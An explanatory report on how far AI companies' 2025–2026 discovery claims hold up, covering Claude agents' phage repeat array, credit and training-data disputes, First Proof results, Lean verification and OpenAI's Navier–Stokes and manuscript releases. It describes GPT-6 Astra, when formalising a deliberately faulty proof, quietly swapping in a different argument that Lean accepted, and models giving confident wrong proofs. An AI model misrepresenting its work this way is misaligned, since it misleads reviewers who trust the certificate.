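The binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose $k$ starting points. Each copy after the first must match the first in $m$ letters, and each letter has a one-in-four chance of matching. With 200,000 stretches of 2,000 letters and a motif of 12 letters (the last two figures are invented), the search would turn up three copies by chance about once, and four copies in only about one such search in 35,000. So an array of 20 evenly spaced copies is not a coincidence, but an array of three on its own could be.

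Real DNA isn't random, and the copies may not be exact. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says these RNA genes are hard to distinguish from random sequence, so the calculation probably makes the repeats look more conspicuous than they are.

There is also evidence from RNA. In its first experiments, Anthropic found that the array produces a series of distinct short RNAs. SMARTmania reports that in earlier published measurements of a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of the RNA copied from the phage's DNA 15 minutes after infection. Mestre, who disputes almost everything else about the announcement, says he had found the same repeats himself.

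### Whether the system was new

The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that Anthropic acknowledged earlier studies of the enzyme and claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the array and an additional protein beside it. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* reports that one of those studies, published in the *Journal of Virology* in 2021, had described the enzyme in a phage named MarsHill and noted a non-coding region next to it. The remaining steps were to see that this region contained repeats and to propose that the enzyme, the protein and the repeats belong together.

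Mestre says that he and his colleagues had already done that. His account appears in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a New York Times article republished by The Irish Times. He came across the enzymes in 2022 and later studied them in Copenhagen, where his group nicknamed them "jumbotrons". He had also consulted briefly for ReNegade Therapeutics, which filed a patent in 2023 that covers a number of reverse transcriptases, including his, and names him as a co-inventor. He says his group had known about the repeats for more than a year but had not yet published them.

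Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, supports this account. He says that he and others had discussed the systems with Mestre for years and that many people in the field know about them. His statement is good evidence that Mestre was working on these enzymes long before September 2026, but it is less specific about the repeats. If the patent filing describes the array as well as the enzymes, then someone had recorded the central observation three years earlier.

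Anthropic replied that it was not aware of any published work describing the ART system. Both this and everything Mestre says can be true. The array was apparently new to the published literature, which is all an agent's search could establish, but not to the specialists who had talked to Mestre. "Previously unpublished" would have been more accurate than "novel".

### How much the agents did alone

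In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that Claude "autonomously discovered" the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The strongest support for this claim is that the instructions did not mention repeats. SMARTmania describes how one agent sent another to examine the DNA just in front of an unusual group of enzymes. The second agent read the sequence as plain text and noted what looked like a CRISPR-like array. It then counted the repeats, measured their spacing and searched the literature before writing a report for human review. Yoon and colleagues base their account on transcripts of the agents' sessions, and also link the behaviour to signals inside the model, Claude Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA.

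Anthropic's scientists did give the agents meaningful direction, though. They chose the family of enzymes, gave the agents five examples, and told them to look for undescribed partner genes beside the enzymes. That last instruction takes an agent very close to where the array lies. Anthropic did not publish the exact prompts, according to The Irish Times, so outsiders can't judge how much further the guidance went.

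The people involved were also unusually well qualified. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News, Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, counts four senior molecular biologists among the preprint's six authors. Yoon, the lead author, used to work in the lab of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London is more impressed by the agents. He considers it a real shift that the AI was given a broad direction and had to pick out what was interesting on its own.

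Anthropic's scientists also ran the laboratory experiments. In their report, they wrote more cautiously that the AI had taken "the first steps of a biological discovery on its own". If the transcripts are as described, they support that wording better than "autonomously discovered". One successful search also doesn't show how often agents with the same instructions would notice the array.

### Mestre's unpublished work and Claude

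Mestre had used Claude for years and had given it a draft of his dissertation and a draft manuscript about the jumbotrons. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team has no access to them.

The New York Times reviewed messages, figures and other records from Mestre that seem to show Claude was extensively involved in his research. The records cannot show what Anthropic did with the material. Mestre told CNN that he could not demonstrate that Anthropic took his work. By then he thought it more plausible that Anthropic's scientists had contributed more prior knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

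He has three main reasons for suspicion. He doubts that agents could have found such rare systems so quickly, and the results closely resemble his. The agents also retrieved the data from a 2022 experiment on phage RNA. His group had analysed the same data in work that it had shared with Claude but not published.

None of these is strong evidence that his work reached the model. If all 950 agents ran for the full 21 hours, they did about 20,000 hours of work in total, which makes the speed less surprising. Two groups that examine the same viruses should find the same repeats, because the repeats are in the DNA. The shared dataset is a more specific coincidence, but it is weak evidence if hardly any other experiments have measured RNA during a jumbo phage infection. Mestre concedes that coincidences happen in a field where people work on similar things.

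Outsiders can't settle the matter without the training data, as in other cases of possible recall. A partial test would be to ask Mythos 5, with no DNA data or internet access, what lies beside the MarsHill enzyme. A detailed description of the array would be a strong sign that the model had already learned about it. Failure to describe it would be weaker evidence that the model hadn't, because models don't always reproduce what they have learned when asked. In October, NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* correctly reported that there was no established evidence that Anthropic had used Mestre's unpublished work.

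The same dispute arose again in November, over vaults. Human cells contain thousands of these hollow protein particles, whose function is unknown. Anthropic reported that Claude had searched 15 billion proteins and found possible vault proteins in bacteria, in single-celled organisms called archaea, and in phages. Mestre said that he had been developing a program, again with Claude's help, to model how such proteins assemble in bacteria and viruses, and he called the overlap suspicious. *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026) reports that Anthropic again denied any influence. A second overlap makes coincidence somewhat less plausible, but other researchers had already reported similar sequences in simple organisms, so both sides had earlier work to build on.

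The vault announcement came with stronger laboratory evidence than the ART one. Of 44 genes that Claude helped to select, 15 yielded protein that the scientists could purify, and seven of those formed vault-like particles under the electron microscope. Outside biologists were less sure how much credit the AI deserved. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) cites Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and had joined the project as an adviser a month earlier. He found the result very exciting but could not easily say how much was due to Claude and how much to the company's enormous resources.

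### Whether ART can edit genes

On the day of the announcement, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic suspected ART "could represent a new gene editing mechanism". The headline of Goel (2026), *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, omits this caution, though Goel explains in the article that nobody knew what ART does. Scripps News reports that shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after the announcement.

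Nobody had shown that the system could edit genes, and Anthropic said it did not know what the system did. The comparison with CRISPR is only about structure, and the two structures differ considerably.

| Feature | CRISPR | ART, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats in the DNA | Yes | Yes, 3 to 21 |
| Typical gap between repeats | About 30 letters | 120 to 220 letters |
| Array produces short RNAs | Yes | Yes |
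| What those RNAs do | Guide an enzyme to its target | Unknown |
| *cas* genes nearby | Yes | No |
| Enzyme's activity shown in experiments | Yes | No |

Anthropic argues that the possibility should be taken seriously because only a few known systems combine these features, and several of them can perform programmable operations on DNA. That is a good reason to run experiments but a poor basis for estimating the chance of success, because biologists have studied the useful systems far more closely than the rest. Anthropic's announcement also listed earlier oddities of nature that transformed biotechnology, including CRISPR, but such a list omits the oddities that led to nothing useful. Reverse transcriptases also have other known roles. Some bacteria use them to detect viruses, and some viruses use them as weapons against rival viruses.

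Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, read the preprint and called the arrays "genuinely intriguing". His comment supports further research on ART, but not a claim about gene editing. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, said the results were very interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing or explain the mechanism.

Laboratory tests have since narrowed one gap in the evidence. On November 18, Keith Robison of the biotechnology company Ginkgo wrote in the Omics! Omics! post *Anyone, Anywhere Can Be An Experimental Biochemist* (2026) that colleagues at Ginkgo's automated laboratory had tested the predicted enzymes and found that several copied RNA into DNA. A caption in the post describes the proteins as active on their own arrays. The experiment cost $14,000 at catalogue prices. Ginkgo sells this service, and Robison presents the result partly as an advertisement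 for it, so a repeat by an independent laboratory would be useful.

Robison had never faulted Anthropic for announcing a result without experiments. Many of his own early papers were purely computational, and the first contained more than 400 observations, too many to test easily. His position is reasonable, because a prediction is a legitimate result if researchers present it as one. The Ginkgo test supports the agents' prediction that these genes code for working reverse transcriptases. To connect the enzyme to the array more firmly, researchers would need to show that it copies its own array's RNA better than other RNA, a comparison Robison doesn't mention. Even that wouldn't show what ART does for the phage during an infection, or whether anyone could use it to change a cell's DNA.

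## Mathematical results announced by AI companies

Someone had to make the ART enzymes in a laboratory to test them, whereas a mathematical proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion. If someone writes the proof in Lean, a computer can check every step. But AI companies usually make claims beyond the truth of a theorem, such as that it is new or important or that their model found it without help, and Lean can't check those claims.

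### The Erdős posts of October 2025

Kevin Weil's deleted post about ten Erdős problems also claimed progress on eleven others. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. One of them, Sébastien Bubeck, knew what GPT-5 had contributed but still wrote that it had "found solutions", which can mean that it worked them out or looked them up. After Thomas Bloom corrected them, the researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts.

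The proofs weren't in doubt, since mathematicians had already published them. The mistake was thinking they were new, based mainly on the word "open" on Bloom's website. A message to Bloom before the announcement would have cleared that up.

The search was still useful. Mathematicians in different fields often describe the same problem in different terms, so those working on a problem may not think to look for the paper that solves it. Bloom, who maintains the list, had missed these papers himself. The Decoder reports that Terence Tao saw such literature searches as the most immediate use of AI in mathematics, ahead of solving the hardest problems. That was in 2025, and seven months later OpenAI announced its counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which was new.

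### First Proof

Eleven mathematicians designed *First Proof* (2026) as a test in which a literature search should not help. They chose ten problems from their own research, kept their proofs unpublished and posted the answers in encrypted form. The problems were lemmas, smaller theorems that mathematicians prove on the way to a larger result. The group released the problems on February 5, 2026, and the answers nine days later.

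The organisers also ran their own tests of LLMs on the problems. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that the models produced confident proofs of all ten, but only those for the ninth and tenth were correct. A nearly identical proof of the ninth already existed. If the models had given each proof a 90% chance of being right, their Brier score would have been 0.65, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time.

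OpenAI was more selective about its unreleased model's attempts. On the day the answers came out, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that six of the ten had "a high chance of being correct". Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) said the same of at least five, the proofs for problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. The company had also thought its proof for problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

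One failure doesn't show that OpenAI was overconfident. If each of six proofs has a 90% chance of being right, there is about a 47% chance that at least one is wrong. The other five are harder to judge, because the organisers did not grade this first batch and OpenAI was relying on its own reading of experts' feedback.

The test also couldn't show what the model could do alone, because OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, asked the model to expand proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI disclosed this and acknowledged that the process was not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation. Google said it had used no human intervention, but there was no way to verify this in the first round. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*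 later put the companies' total at eight problems at least partly solved, compared with three for everyone else.

For the second batch, in June 2026, anonymous experts graded the answers under stricter rules, which only OpenAI and three academic groups accepted. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that seven of the ten problems received at least one proof that the graders considered essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. This total uses the best answer to each problem from any of the four systems, so it doesn't show that any single system solved seven.

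The organisers ran the third batch themselves, giving each of five systems 24 hours and one attempt. Thirty experts reviewed the anonymised proofs. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports the results, which came out on October 14.

| System | Correct proofs (of 10) |
|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | 4 |
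| Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 (declined five problems) |
| Humanize, an open-weight system | 0 |

Correctness scores ran from -1 to 1, and a blank answer scored 0. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one -1, a system that thinks its proof has a probability $p$ of being right can expect a score of

$$p \times 1 + (1-p)\times(-1) = 2p - 1$$

It should therefore submit the proof only if $p$ is above one half. This scoring rewards a system for recognising its own bad proofs, which the LLMs in the organisers' first tests did not do. Siege submitted five proofs, three of which were correct. Ten problems are too few to rank the leading systems, and *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the second and third batches because both the problems and the scoring changed.

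### What a Lean proof guarantees

Dozens of experts had to read the answers for First Proof. Lean replaces much of that reading. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier results. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

*Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, explains that an author can weaken the certificate's guarantee by adding an axiom that assumes what needs proving, or by leaving the placeholder "sorry" where a step is missing. Both are easy to detect, because Lean can list everything a theorem depends on.

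It is harder to tell whether the formal statement means the same as the sentence in the paper. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so 2 - 3 equals 0. A translator who overlooks this could write a statement that looks right but is much easier to prove than the real problem, and Lean would accept a proof of it. Someone who knows both Lean and the subject has to compare the two versions. This is usually far less work than checking the proof, since a statement may take a few lines and its proof hundreds of pages.

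A Lean proof also doesn't establish that the proof in the paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the claim that

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

is never negative when $x \ge -1$. The claim is true, because $p(x) = (x-1)^2(x+1)$. They wrote a faulty proof that used $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead. (At $x = 0$ this gives -1, while $p(0) = 1$.) When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write their argument in Lean, it returned a proof with the right factors, and Lean accepted it. Anyone who heard only that the proof had passed Lean might have trusted the faulty version.

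This happens because an AI translating a written proof into Lean revises its code until Lean accepts it, and nothing penalises it for switching to a different argument. If the written proof is wrong, the AI can succeed only by switching.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

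Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity, $p$ is its pressure, $\nu$ is its viscosity, and $f$ is an external force. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether motion that starts smooth always stays smooth.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 8, 2026) announced that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. An internal model had found a smooth force that sets a fluid at rest spinning in an ever tighter and faster vortex. The fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time, while its energy stays finite. This result corresponds to two of the four statements in the official problem, and proving either would solve it. It does not show that this can happen without an outside force.

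The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and took 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it. OpenAI released the paper and the Lean code, and said it did not intend to claim the prize.

Two weeks later, mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from the 166-page paper, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing". It is unusual for people to have good reason to think a major theorem is true when hardly anyone can explain why.

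Bastounis and colleagues then found that the paper and the Lean code don't contain the same proof. In one lemma, the paper bounds the solution of an equation, written $N^{-1}F$, in terms of the input $F$. The closest result in the Lean code has a different bound:

$$\text{Paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m\|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

Each norm measures the largest size of a function and its derivatives up to the order shown, and $C_m$ and $K_m$ are constants. The paper's bound on $m$ derivatives of the solution requires $m+4$ derivatives of the input, while the bound in the Lean code requires $m+5$, so the Lean result is weaker. In a second example, the paper and the Lean code differ in both the bound and the method of proof.

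Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the paper is wrong. Lean accepted the final theorem, apparently without needing the paper's stronger bound, so an error in the lemma that gives this bound would not make the theorem false. It would still matter, because mathematicians often reuse the intermediate steps of a proof. Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI answered that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. That would explain the mismatch between the paper and the Lean code, but the written proof would still lack a complete check.

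Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can be guaranteed to translate every piece of mathematical prose faithfully. People can still compare this particular paper with its code, as the three of them did for two estimates.

### Who deserves the credit

OpenAI began its attempt on September 1, after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. It later realised that the rumours concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had a result for the forced Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity acted on by an outside force. OpenAI acknowledges that they were first to that result. Its own agents had solved a version of the Euler problem without the force.

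Buckmaster and Alpöge alleged that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this and says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before the two made it public. It says it's unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Outsiders can't settle this without the training data, as in the dispute over Mestre's enzymes. OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly, which counts against direct copying but not against the influence of an idea.

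By OpenAI's own account, people contributed to the result. The rumours suggested that the problem could be solved, and staff moved agents to it after the Euler result looked promising. They also used OpenAI's Codex software to pass the best insights from one group of agents to another. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and mathematicians had made a lot of progress by then. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, told NPR that everyone had expected this to be the next Millennium problem to be solved. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) traces Buckmaster and Alpöge's approach to a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started. It is fair to say that an AI system produced the proof, but the episode is poor evidence that an AI would have chosen the problem or solved it without that recent work.

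Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that more than 8,000 mathematicians signed a statement complaining that OpenAI had left no time for a proper write-up or for citing earlier research.

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI grouped the 722 manuscripts it released on October 6 into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Exceptions to the standard procedure included a result about the Riemann zeta function, whose write-up humans edited for readability, and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture.

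Some of the claims would be major theorems if correct. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems, and an answer to a 1940s question about operator algebras. The claimed zeta result is that the function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis would require that there are none with real part above 1/2.

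Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's manuscripts have Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and described the manuscripts as raw research data rather than finished papers. This warning was clear and accurate, but it applies to more than half of the main results, and readers have to check the repository to find out which ones.

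Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised 14 others. The revisions repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and, in one case, fixed an outdated citation. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae says outside experts found it.

Independent confirmation has been slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 number theory manuscripts and told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant to him and just one had a Lean proof. Fields may therefore differ widely from the 42% average. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

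Poor writing makes checking harder. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them, although Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he read cited other researchers better. Melissa Lee of Monash University writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. When she asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the high-profile results, it labelled at least one "a serious hallucination". This is weak evidence against the result, since a less capable model can easily fail to follow a correct proof.

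A Lean proof wouldn't resolve all of these doubts. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out that such a proof establishes neither the novelty of a result nor its importance. Someone still has to search for earlier results for each of the 372 families, which OpenAI failed to do for the ten Erdős problems. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks the company should have started by announcing the manuscripts that had Lean proofs. Readers would then have had far fewer possible errors to deal with and more time for questions that only people can answer.

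### How many problems the models tried

OpenAI says it posed about 4,000 problems to the model. If each of the 372 families corresponds to one problem, the model solved about 9% of them, or about 4% if only families with a Lean proof count. Both estimates are rough because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, which could make them too low, and undetected errors could make them too high.

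It is also unclear who chose the problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions were too specific, or too contrary to what experts believed, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer when the magazine asked about this. A success rate on such problems would mean little, because a model could pose questions it was already likely to answer correctly. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help to settle the matter. The company has not published the prompts either, although the advisory group of mathematicians it set up in September had urged AI companies to disclose them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

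The FrontierMath Erdős test that Adamczewski and Bloom ran for Epoch AI in September 2026 has a clearer denominator of 68 problems that Erdős posed. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), so its true success rate on similar problems could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%. The test may also underrate the systems slightly, because it counted a correct proof as a failure if the system couldn't write it in Lean.

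The two rates don't measure how much better OpenAI's internal model is than Astra, because the problems and budgets were different. In September, before it released any of the manuscripts, OpenAI announced that its model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. That is a remarkable achievement if the proofs hold, but a model that solved only 3% of the open problems it tried could match it by trying 4,000, of which it would solve about 120.

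### A proof that outsiders can't read

OpenAI announced three more results on October 26 and released two of them, which experts can start reading. One is a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a needle needs to turn around in, for every number of dimensions. The other is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast algorithms can solve certain problems.

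The third result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics and is the subject of another Millennium problem. OpenAI says its model has proved that the theory exists in the mathematical sense, which is one part of that problem. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Such caution would have helped with the October manuscripts, but OpenAI has already announced a conclusion that nobody outside can check.
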